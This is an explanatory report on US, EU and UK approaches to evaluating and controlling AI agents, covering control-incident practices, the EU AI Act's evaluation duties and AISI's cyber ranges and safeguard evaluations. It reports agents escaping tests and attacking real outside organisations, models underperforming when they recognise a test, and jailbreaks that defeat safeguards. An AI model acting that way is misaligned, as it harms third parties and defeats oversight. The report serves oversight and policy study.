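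Under the second practice, an organisation should decide in advance how to recognise an incident and score its severity, and it should run drills. It should also record near-misses, in which nothing went seriously wrong but easily could have, because they can reveal the same gaps in its controls as damaging incidents. The agencies list severity scoring as future work, so organisations will have to devise their own scores for now. Johnson reports that the agencies also want senior executives to take part personally in decisions to pause or restart a project, after being told the risks.

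The practices "may also apply" to deployers, but in a release on 20 October, NSA (2026) strongly encouraged every organisation that uses AI to adopt them. Single-use infrastructure and regular drills may be excessive for a small company with an agent that pays invoices. The company would get most of the benefit from tight permissions and a reliable way to stop the agent, and both are compatible with the May guidance.

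### Auditors and notification

The agencies advise companies to have independent external auditors and evaluators assess the controls and monitoring around agent tests. Just over two weeks earlier, six developers had promised in the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities to have their internal controls independently assessed.

People disagree about who these outsiders should be. According to Johnson, critics argue that Anthropic and OpenAI rely too heavily on a few little-known organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research, and ask why the companies don't use established cybersecurity or incident response firms. The criticism is persuasive on containment, because those firms routinely secure networks and reconstruct break-ins. But specialist AI evaluators probably have more experience in working out why a model went beyond its instructions, so a developer could hire both.

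METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that developers rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor and restrain models under test, because the tests produce too much data for people to read. Any auditor would therefore also have to check whether the AI monitors work, perhaps by staging violations and counting how many the monitors catch.

The ninth practice, notifying the government, is as voluntary as the others. Some reporting is mandatory under other rules, such as California's SB 53. A federal rule under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act is still pending, and was awaiting White House review on 10 November, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). That rule may not cover control incidents anyway, because it concerns cyber incidents at critical infrastructure organisations, and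 a control incident need not involve a break-in.

### The third parties harmed

Ariel Parnes (2026) argues in a TechRadar opinion piece of 3 December, *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, that the practices leave victims "dangerously exposed".

The practices take victims into account. Under the second, organisations should set up channels for outsiders to report incidents and send information, and the eighth is to coordinate with affected parties. A company that did both well would learn of harm sooner and could help the victim limit it.

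But the criticism is largely right that the organisations running the agents have control. The document is addressed to them, and a victim depends on one of them to notice the incident, admit it and get in touch. If the researchers who suspect hundreds of undetected escapes are correct, many victims will never hear from anyone. A voluntary practice also gives victims no right to be told and no compensation. For that, they have to turn to other law, as the plaintiffs suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident have done.

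### Why deliberate misuse falls outside the October practices

A control incident consists of significant actions that neither the operator nor any adversary told the agent to take. Deliberate misuse does not qualify, because the user told the agent to act, whether he counts as the operator or as an adversary. NIST, NSA and CISA apply the same reasoning to a model with a deliberately planted backdoor, treating the resulting actions as instructed.

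An agent's action is a control incident if nobody directed that particular action, even if the task involved an attack. Suppose an evaluator tells an agent to break into a practice network, but the agent breaks into a real company's network instead. This is a control incident because the evaluator did not ask for that intrusion. If a criminal had told the agent to attack the same company, it would not be a control incident, even if the damage were identical.

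The NSA blurred this distinction in its release by describing control incidents as significant actions with real-world impact "outside of the user's intent". That description would include a hijacked agent forwarding the company's files, since its user never wanted it to. The document excludes hijacking but includes actions that affect nobody outside the organisation. A company deciding what to record should use the document's definition.

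| Who directs the harmful action? | May 2026 guidance | October 2026 practices |
|---|---|---|
| An employee using the company's agent | Covers it, mainly through permissions and approval | Outside the definition |
| An outsider who plants instructions | Covers it | Outside the definition |
| Nobody | Covers it | The main subject |
| A criminal running his own agent | Offers little | Outside the definition |

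The narrow definition is sensible because an agent that oversteps its instructions needs better containment, whereas dealing with a user who gives criminal instructions requires refusals, account checks and sometimes the police. Some of the October practices would still help against misuse, especially keeping evidence and the ability to shut an agent down. Monitoring for unexpected activity may help less, because an agent committing fraud for its user can appear to be working normally. A company could therefore follow all ten practices and record no control incidents while customers use its agent to commit crimes.

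NIST's November report on incident management uses a broader definition of an AI incident, which includes harm from misuse. The report lists an update to NIST's general guidelines on cybersecurity incident response as future work. That update could give companies a single procedure for both AI and cybersecurity incidents.

The newest federal advice on criminals who use agents is addressed to their potential victims. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert dated 30 November, warns of attackers using ready-made software in which AI agents automate stages of an intrusion. CISA had already responded to many incidents at federal civilian agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure organisations.

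The alert is also relevant to marginal risk. CISA found that these tools let attackers work faster and attack more organisations, using the same techniques against the same flaws. The 2025 misuse draft called this effect automation, and CISA's cases show that it now occurs outside the laboratory. "Numerous" is too vague to show how large the effect is. CISA's advice is mostly familiar: expose fewer systems to the internet, install security updates promptly, use logins that resist phishing and limit what each account can do.

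## What does the European Union require?

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, requires developers of the most advanced AI models to evaluate them. By contrast, most US advice on evaluating agents for misuse is voluntary. A voluntary EU code of practice describes how developers can meet the requirement. The AI Office, part of the European Commission (the EU's executive), enforces the rules, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers that fail to evaluate their models.

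### Which models the Act covers

The AI Act's heaviest duties apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The Act defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to capabilities matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models, and that has a significant impact on the EU market, either through the model's reach or through harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

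The simplest test is computing power. According to the law firm Steptoe, the Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The Commission can also designate a model on other grounds, including its autonomy and how it uses tools.

A common rule of thumb puts training at about six operations for each parameter and each token, a token being a word or part of one. By that rule, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about

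6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations

which is just below the threshold. With 20 trillion tokens the total would be 1.2 × 10²⁵, and the Act would presume that the model qualifies. The thresholds in California and New York are ten times higher and come with a revenue test, so the EU duty can reach smaller models and smaller companies.

Article 55 of the Act, reproduced in RGPD's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, requires developers to evaluate their models with "protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The evaluation must include adversarial testing, or red-teaming. Developers must also reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect their models from attack. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. For models released before that date, developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's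 *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

### The Code of Practice

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) prescribes tests and names particular kinds of misuse, while Article 55 does neither. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues chaired the expert groups that worked on the Code's Safety and Security chapter, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025.

*Article 55* requires a developer that follows neither an approved code nor a European harmonised standard to show the Commission "alternative adequate means" of compliance. Signing the Code should bring less paperwork and more legal certainty, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, but it isn't conclusive proof of compliance.

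The chapter commits a developer to the following steps before it puts a new model on the market:

1. Write a framework that sets risk tiers and describes the safeguards each tier would need.
2. Identify the systemic risks the model could create.
3. Develop scenarios for how each risk could lead to harm.
4. Evaluate the model, then estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be.
5. Compare the results with the tiers, leaving a safety margin.
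6. Go ahead only if the risks are acceptable. If they aren't, add safeguards or restrict the model and repeat the assessment.
7. Report to the AI Office.

Whatever else a developer identifies, it has to assess four risks every time. Three of them are mainly about misuse.

| Risk | What the developer has to consider |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Whether the model makes such attacks or accidents much easier or more damaging |
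| Cyber offence | Whether it enables large-scale, sophisticated attacks, for example by finding flaws or writing exploits automatically |
| Harmful manipulation | Whether it helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers |

The other is loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct or shut down a model. This is closer to the control incidents that US agencies described in October 2026.

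The weapons and cyber entries come close to the idea of marginal risk, because they concern whether a model significantly lowers the barriers for attackers or increases the damage they can do. But the chapter doesn't specify what to assume attackers already have, so two uplift studies could use different baselines and both comply.

Much ordinary misuse of agents may also escape full assessment. For example, an employee who gets an agent to send customers false bank details isn't carrying out a large-scale, sophisticated cyberattack. Developers must consider a longer list of possible risks, including privacy breaches and child sexual abuse material, but they only have to further analyse the risks they judge to be systemic.

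### Limits set in advance

For each of the four mandatory risks, the developer must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that the current model has not reached. The developer decides where to set the tiers but must justify them to the AI Office, which sees the unredacted framework.

Suppose a developer's highest cyber tier begins when an agent can break into a defended practice network in 20% of attempts. Its new agent succeeds in 6 of 50 runs, or 12%. The approximate 95% confidence interval is 6% to 24%, so the true rate could be above 20%. Attackers may also build a better scaffold after release. The Code's safety margin has to allow for weak elicitation and later improvements in capability, so a cautious developer would apply the safeguards it had planned for the highest tier.

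The second draft of the U.S. AI Safety Institute's misuse guidance dropped the risk thresholds that developers would set in advance. The European text keeps these thresholds but doesn't specify numbers, so a lenient developer can still set a high threshold.

### What the evaluation appendix demands

Appendix 3 of the chapter sets out how developers must test a model during the full assessment. It is more specific about agents than readers might expect, given the Code's focus on models.

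Evaluators must use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art. They must minimise the risk of underestimating the model's capabilities, and the risk that the model deliberately does badly because it has recognised a test. The suggested methods are adjusting the computing power the model can use per task, fine-tuning it, and changing its prompts, scaffold and tools.

Developers must meet two minimum standards. First, they must "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors" in the relevant scenario. If the scenario involves a ransomware gang that can write its own scaffold and pay for 50 attempts, a single attempt with a basic scaffold isn't enough. Second, they must match the way they expect people to use the model, with "equivalent scaffolding and/or tool access". Expected uses include planned products and known uses of similar models, so a developer that knows customers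 run its current model as a coding agent must test the next one as a coding agent too, unless it can rule out that use.

The appendix sets no budget for the imagined attacker. Elsewhere, where the Code covers protecting models from theft, it describes non-state outsiders as roughly equivalent to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals with several months, up to €1 million and their own attack infrastructure. An evaluator could use this description for a cyber scenario, and a test that took an afternoon and cost a few hundred euros would clearly fall short of it.

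The evaluation team needs the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, where appropriate, and enough computing power for long and repeated runs. At least 20 business days is considered appropriate for most evaluations. The safeguards also need testing, including against attempts to jailbreak the model or remove its protections by fine-tuning.

Results must be accurate, reproducible and informative about behaviour outside the test. Suggested good practices include using large enough samples, repeating runs under different conditions and reading transcripts closely.

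Developers also have to bring in independent outside evaluators, who must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the company. In the second US draft, independence is only one factor in choosing a red team. The Code allows two exceptions. A developer doesn't need outside evaluators if its model is at least as safe as one that already qualifies as a reference, or if it searches early and finds nobody qualified, for instance after a public call lasting 20 business days. In the second case, it has to allow for the added uncertainty. This exception could matter a good deal, because few organisations specialise in this work.

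The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares these requirements with what eight AI companies published about their tests. It records practices such as setting flexible limits on how much text a model can produce in cyber tests, and counting a biological or chemical task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. Publishing these details helps outsiders judge whether a low score means low capability or weak elicitation.

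### Reports and incidents

The developer must normally give the AI Office its report by the time the model goes on the market. The developer can take up to 15 more business days if it submits an interim report and the office considers it to be acting in good faith. The full report must justify the decision to go ahead, give all relevant test results and explain how evaluators elicited the model's abilities. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. For an agent, a sample could be the transcript of a whole task, which would help the office spot a test the agent failed because a tool was broken.

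The regulator learns far more from the report than the public does, because developers publish only summaries, and only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The office does not have to approve the report before release. A developer may also redact it where national security law requires. A US company might therefore have to withhold its results on the National Security Agency's classified benchmark.

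Under the Code, a developer has to update its report if something undermines its case that the risks are acceptable, such as the model getting access to additional tools. This matters for agents because a model that was safe enough as a chatbot may not be once it can run commands. If the developer makes the change itself, it has to finish the new assessment before offering the changed model.

Serious incidents have their own deadlines, which run from when the developer learns that its model was involved:

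| Incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days |

These deadlines apply whether or not anyone told the model to cause harm. If a group used a signatory's agent to break into companies, as happened in the 2025 espionage campaign, the developer would probably have to report it within five days. The US practices of October 2026 do not cover such cases.

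### Who has signed

The Commission's list had 21 full signatories in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The company xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has to show in other ways that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. Many of the full signatories may never need the safety chapter, because it applies only to models with systemic risk.

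Meta is the most prominent developer that hasn't signed the Code. It declined because it thought the Code would harm innovation in Europe, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba aren't on the list of signatories either. All three release open-weight models, which they can't withdraw after release. Article 55 still applies to any of their models that have systemic risk and are on the EU market, but the AI Office can't rely on the Code's procedure to check them.

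To sell their most advanced models in Europe, US companies must test them for misuse, though no known US federal statute requires such testing.

### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the AI Office gained the power to demand information, evaluate models and restrict access to them, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million for companies with a turnover below €500 million.

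The office has few people for this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in late July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser on testing and opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which could bring in evidence that developers don't volunteer.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about Article 55 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The requests went to more than 30 companies and were a preliminary step before any formal investigation (The Star, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, 2026). The questions covered protection against security threats, independent external testing and monitoring after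 release (Soares, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026). The answers on external testing could show how far developers follow the evaluation appendix.

Since then, the office has concentrated on OpenAI and Anthropic. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported in October that the EU was looking into both companies because their agents had hacked outside organisations. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which summarises the Euronews report, says the AI Office had considered the documents the companies offered voluntarily insufficient.

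*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that in November the Commission asked for more information, including how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor. On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission was still studying the replies. Bloomberg had reported that formal investigations could begin that month. No fines, restrictions or recalls under these rules are known so far.

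The incidents behind these inquiries were control incidents, so they are little evidence of how strictly the office will judge a developer's evaluation of deliberate misuse. They have also exposed a legal dispute over models that are still in testing. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around placing products on the market. It is hard to see how the office could withdraw a model that nobody has released. The Commission replies that the duty to assess and reduce risks starts with the large pre-training run and lasts until the model is retired.

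The Code commits signatories to manage risks during development, which supports the Commission's position on what they have promised, but it doesn't settle which penalties the office can impose before release. According to Soares, Brussels has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report after its models escaped a test in May and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages.

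### How the Act applies to agents

The European Commission addresses agents mainly in a short entry on its help site, *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* The Act has no separate category for agents. An agent typically contains a general-purpose model and is also an AI system, so the rules for both can apply. ECIJA's *European Commission confirms that AI brokers are subject to RIA* (2026) reported the clarification in May.

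Suppose a company builds a customer service agent on a model with systemic risk. The model's developer has to assess the risks under Article 55. The Act's bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people also apply to the agent and may require safeguards in its design. Since August 2026, people generally have to be told that they are dealing with an AI system. Those who modify or deploy a model can also have their own duties.

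The Commission calls its thinking on agents preliminary. It points to parts of the Code that already cover autonomy, tools and interactions between AI systems, and it has invited bids for technical help with evaluating agents' safety and security. The EU still has no detailed protocol for testing an agent for misuse. The entry helps companies by settling whether the Act applies, but evaluators will find much more practical advice in the Code's appendix.

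### The Digital Omnibus

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems, which are those used in sensitive areas such as employment, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the rules for most of these systems will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products that already have their own safety rules, they will apply from 2 August 2028.

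The extra requirements may therefore take another year or more to apply to an agent that screens job applicants. But the delay did not affect Article 55, and the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models began on schedule.

The amendments also added a ban, in force since 2 December 2026, on AI systems for making child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, explained the ban before it took effect. Developers of these systems can't decide for themselves whether the risk is acceptable.

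### Objections and replies

The EU's evaluation duty arguably applies to models more than agents. Samwald and colleagues state that their chapter is relevant only to developers of models with systemic risk "and not AI systems". An agent builder could combine a model below the threshold with an excellent scaffold and never have to evaluate it under this duty.

Developers have to account for foreseeable scaffolds, tools and computing resources, and monitor their models inside their own products. This works well for a company such as Anthropic, which makes both the Claude models and Claude Code. It works less well when someone outside the company builds the agent, because the model's developer can account only for uses it knows about or can foresee. The chapter also lists collusion and conflict between AI systems as sources of risk, but doesn't say how to test for them.

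Meta's objection about innovation is part of a wider complaint that the rules burden developers. The procedure takes a lot of staff time, and outside evaluators add to the cost. The chapter's drafters replied, in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, that they had assumed it would cover only about 5 to 15 companies. Smaller companies can also use simpler methods, and models no riskier than earlier ones need less work. But the drafters warned that the 10²⁵ threshold might not stay appropriate. As training budgets grow, more companies will cross it with models that are no longer among the most advanced, and the burden will be harder to justify.

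Another difficulty is that the rules depend heavily on the phrase "state of the art". The Future Society's *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that neither the Act nor the Code explains what makes a practice qualify. The think tank proposes that a broad community of experts work this out through a continuing process. A fixed list of tests would soon be out of date, but a flexible standard gives a developer more room to defend a weak evaluation, at least until the AI Office or a court rejects one.

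Some critics think the rules require too little proof. In an open letter that Uuk describes, The Future Society and other groups argue that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. The AI Office may legally run its own evaluations, but its unit of 36 people could probably repeat only a few of the developers' tests.

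## How do the UK institute and the international network test agents?

The United Kingdom has no known equivalent of Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, so developers there have no general duty to test models for misuse. The country contributes mainly through its AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. AISI tests advanced models, some before release, and publishes its methods and many of its findings. It also coordinates an international network of similar institutes. Neither AISI nor the network can order a developer to run a test or hold back a model.

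### Five steps for evaluating safeguards

In early 2025 the institute published *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, a paper on evaluating misuse safeguards, with a template of questions for developers to answer. The paper describes these safeguards as technical measures that prevent users from getting harmful information or actions out of a model. Because this description includes actions, it applies to agents. The US misuse draft of January 2025 covers everything from threat profiles to release, while the British paper covers only safeguards and explains more fully how to argue that they are good enough.

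The first step is to state what the safeguards must achieve. Developers usually have a usage policy, such as a rule that users may not carry out malicious cyberattacks with the model. AISI suggests turning this into a requirement that the safeguards prevent users from doing so. The developer should also specify which attackers it is considering and what it assumes. For a coding agent, the requirement might be that a person with no security training and an ordinary paid account can't get it to break into a company's network. A red team can test whether the safeguards meet this requirement, which it couldn't do with a rule about how users should behave.

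The second step is to describe the planned safeguards. AISI sorts them into three kinds, which the table lists with invented examples for a coding agent.

| Kind | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System safeguards | Stop people who have access from getting harmful behaviour | A filter that checks each command before the agent runs it |
| Access safeguards | Keep attackers out altogether | Identity checks and account bans |
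| Maintenance safeguards | Keep the other two working over time | Rewards for people who report new ways round the filter |

Protection against theft of the model is outside the paper's scope. Developers can also withhold commercially sensitive details from some readers.

Next, the developer gathers evidence that the safeguards work. It can have a red team attack the whole system or single components, run the model on existing sets of harmful requests, or use AI to search for weaknesses automatically. AISI wants third parties to collect some of this evidence or assess what the developer has collected. Fixed sets of requests take the least effort to use but probably provide the weakest evidence, judging by the US hijacking tests of January 2025.

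In the fourth step, the developer plans to repeat the assessment regularly, because people keep finding new ways to get models to ignore their restrictions, known as jailbreaks. A safeguard that works at release may fail a month later even if the model hasn't changed.

Finally, the developer decides whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and explains in writing why the safeguards meet the requirements and will continue to do so. AISI recommends asking outsiders to critique this explanation and perhaps publishing a redacted version.

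The process has no pass mark, so a developer could set itself an easy requirement, meet it and still follow all five steps. Outside readers would at least be able to see from the written requirement how little the developer had promised. Companies can also measure their safeguards in ways that don't allow comparison. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, finds no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards are effective or to compare them across models. It makes seven recommendations towards a standard.

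### From red-teaming to an estimate of risk

A developer needs more than a red-team result, such as 30 hours to defeat a safeguard, to decide whether to release a model. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) tries to show how such a result can inform that decision. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. AISI wrote this one with Redwood Research, MATS and MIT, for an imaginary developer that offers an AI assistant through its own service.

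The developer's red team first estimates how much effort an attacker needs to get round the safeguards. Testing all the safeguards together is often impractical, so the team can test components separately and combine the results. The developer then enters the estimate into an "uplift model", along with capability test results and an analysis of likely attackers. According to AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, the model estimates how much the extra effort dissuades people from misuse.

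A simplified version with invented numbers shows the reasoning. Suppose 500 people a year want to attack small companies. With older tools each has a 4% chance of success, and with an unprotected agent the chance is 10%. If all 500 used the agent, there would be

500 × (0.10 − 0.04) = 30

more successful attacks a year. Now suppose the safeguards take 30 hours to defeat and only 50 of the 500 would persist that long, while the rest go back to their older tools. The agent then adds 50 × 0.06 = 3 attacks. If someone later posts a jailbreak that takes half an hour, and 400 people are willing to use it, the figure rises to 24. A developer that had set its limit at 5 would have to respond quickly. For this reason the safety case includes a continuing measure of risk after release, for example from a programme that pays people to report jailbreaks.

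The red team can measure the 30 hours, but the number of people who would persist is much harder to know because researchers can't readily survey criminals. The final estimate is proportional to that number. Writing the assumption down still helps, since a critic can replace 50 with 150 and see that the agent would then add 9 attacks, which is above the limit.

The method also depends on the developer controlling access, so it doesn't suit open-weight models. AISI mentions other ways to justify a release, such as showing that the model isn't capable enough to be dangerous or making society more resilient to attacks.

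Safeguards have improved since the institute began testing them. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* announced AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report in December 2025. The announcement says that the time AISI's red team needed to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on many kinds of request, rose from minutes to hours between generations of models, though every system tested could still be bypassed in some way.

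### AgentHarm and its successors

*AgentHarm* (2024), a benchmark that the company Gray Swan made with the institute, was an early attempt to test whether agents would carry out criminal tasks as well as talk about them. It has 110 basic tasks in 11 categories of harm, including fraud and cybercrime. To complete one, an agent has to use several tools in turn, for example to look up a person and then message them. The tools are harmless imitations with no effect outside the test.

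*AgentHarm* scores how well an agent carries out a malicious task as well as whether it refuses, because a jailbreak can stop a model from refusing but also leave it too confused to do the task. Several leading models of 2024 carried out many of the malicious tasks without any jailbreak. Simple jailbreaks made others comply, and those models kept most of their ability. The public release leaves out 30% of the tasks to allow later checks on whether developers trained on the public ones.

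*AgentHarm* is now two years old and mainly of historical interest. Because it uses imitation tools, it can't measure whether an agent would overcome the obstacles in a real network, and its public tasks may now be in training data. Gray Swan and AISI later ran the much larger hijacking competition with CAISI. The institute moved to longer tasks in simulated networks to test capability.

### How long a cyber task can an agent finish?

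One of AISI's measures is the "time horizon", the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. AISI timed experts on more than a third of the tasks in its basic cyber suite and used experts' estimates for the rest. The tasks involve finding and exploiting weaknesses in small, self-contained systems. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in spring 2026, AISI expected Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, to succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

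In November 2025 AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months. If the doubling time is d months, the horizon grows in a year by a factor of

2^(12/d)

which is about 2.8 for 8 months and 5.9 for 4.7 months. The estimate rests on few models, but leaving out any one of them moves it only between 4.1 and 5.0 months. METR's results for software tasks implied a similar doubling time of 4.2 months.

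Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted, and the method began to become unreliable. The longest task in the suite takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take 8 hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time. GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time, and also the sixth once AISI removed its limit on how much text the model could process. When a model completes even the longest tasks, the suite can show that its time horizon is long but can't measure how long.

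That limit was 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI kept it low and used a simple scaffold so that results would stay comparable from year to year. In its simulated networks, it allowed up to 100 million tokens and thought that more would have helped. The time horizon is therefore a reasonable guide to the speed of progress, but it doesn't show well what a well-funded attacker could do, because such an attacker would use more tokens and a better scaffold.

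### The cyber ranges

A cyber range is a simulated network in which an agent attempts a whole attack. In "The Last Ones", an agent that already has a foothold in a small company's network must complete a chain of 32 steps. A newer version of Mythos Preview finished it in 6 of 10 attempts in spring 2026, and finished a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10. AISI has acknowledged that the ranges had no active defenders at that time and did not penalize agents for setting off alerts.

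AISI published results from Zero Energy, its newest and hardest range, on 1 December 2026. The range simulates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, and took five months to design, build and secure. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. The builders of earlier ranges had left a route for the agent to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that Zero Energy has stronger controls and no deliberately planted route.

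The agent starts with a computer on the network and no login details. Its goal is to recover the scrambled form of the main administrator's password in the research division, which would give it control of the Windows machines there. It gets no other instructions. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, and Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, report these results:

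| Model | Completed runs in which it succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both successful models formed hypotheses, tested them and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI hadn't seen models do in its earlier ranges. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

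Twelve successes in twelve runs don't prove that the model always succeeds. If the runs are independent, a model with a true success rate of 78% would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding in all twelve. Even 78% would be very high for a network with good defences. The cost is perhaps more striking, because the EU Code of Practice's rules on model theft describe outside attackers with up to €1 million to spend, enough for thousands of median runs.

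Some features of the test made it easier than a real attack. Automated protection ran on the machines, but no security staff watched the network or responded to the intrusion. AISI had switched off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. A mistake in the router's settings let the agents pose as machines inside the network, so they could skip breaking into the outer computers. The result is therefore better evidence of what these models can do inside a network than of how they would get in.

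Zorz reports AISI's view that the agents might also have performed better with an improved scaffold, a larger budget or a human guiding them. AISI didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker, so Zero Energy gives no direct figure for marginal risk. AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, which a member of the public would have to get past.

Zero Energy has already lost much of its value as a measure. It separated GPT-5.6 Sol from its two successors, but both successors succeed every time, so it can compare them only on speed and cost. The result has still had practical uses. AISI said the result supports OpenAI's view that both models meet the company's own "Critical" threshold for cyber capability, and the National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to reassess their resilience.

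AISI ran the GPT-6.2 Astra tests from 10 to 13 November, some weeks after changing its procedures. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) had disclosed that agents in a cyber test in July took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, and the institute then paused its riskiest tests. Before resuming, it tightened control of internet access, began monitoring runs as they happened and reconsidered how it designs tests, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The agents in July had internet access because a real attacker would have it, so the new limits make the tests somewhat less realistic.

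### Open-weight models and human attackers

Evaluators can learn little about an open-weight model from its safeguards, so AISI also tracks how far such models trail the leading models. In 2025 they were 6 to 10 months behind on cyber tasks. Results up to February 2026 showed a smaller gap, though AISI cautioned that these results didn't predict whether open-weight models would match the later jump by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If the gap stayed the same, defenders would have well under a year between when a new attack capability first appears and when it reaches a model anyone can download.

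AISI and CAISI also study particular models together. In July 2026 they published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026), which covers a Chinese model. In one test, they give a model a software vulnerability and measure whether it can develop a complete, working exploit. An agent that does well could help attackers use flaws that are already public, which is a narrower skill than finding new ones.

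The institute needs experiments with people to measure marginal risk. It commissioned the research organisation RAND to run a randomised trial with 157 participants between September 2025 and January 2026. Only half had AI tools, and both groups attempted challenges in network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting flaws. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* explains that the trial was designed to show how much AI helps lower-skilled attackers, and in which settings. This design comes much closer to measuring marginal risk than a range does. It is also slow, and both models that solved Zero Energy appeared after the trial had ended.

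### Biology and chemistry

Biological tests can't be as realistic as cyber tests, so AISI tests knowledge, planning and laboratory work separately. Its private question sets in biology and chemistry cover general knowledge, experimental design and laboratory techniques. AISI reports that experts score 38% on the biology set and 48% on the chemistry set. A model first beat the biologists in 2024. Later models have far outscored them, and performance in chemistry is catching up quickly.

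Answering questions is different from doing laboratory work, so AISI also tested whether people without expertise could write workable instructions for recovering a virus, which means recreating it from scratch. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that they were almost five times as likely to succeed with AI as with the internet alone. AISI checked the instructions in a laboratory. Agents that can search and run code can also help with parts of biological design or even automate them, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*.

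Another trial gives a reason for caution about the fivefold figure. In an experiment described in activesite's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, 153 people with very little laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete a series of hands-on laboratory tasks. Half could use only the internet, and half could also use leading AI models from mid-2025. AI gave no statistically significant advantage in completing the full set of core tasks needed to make a virus, although the results leaned in its favour overall.

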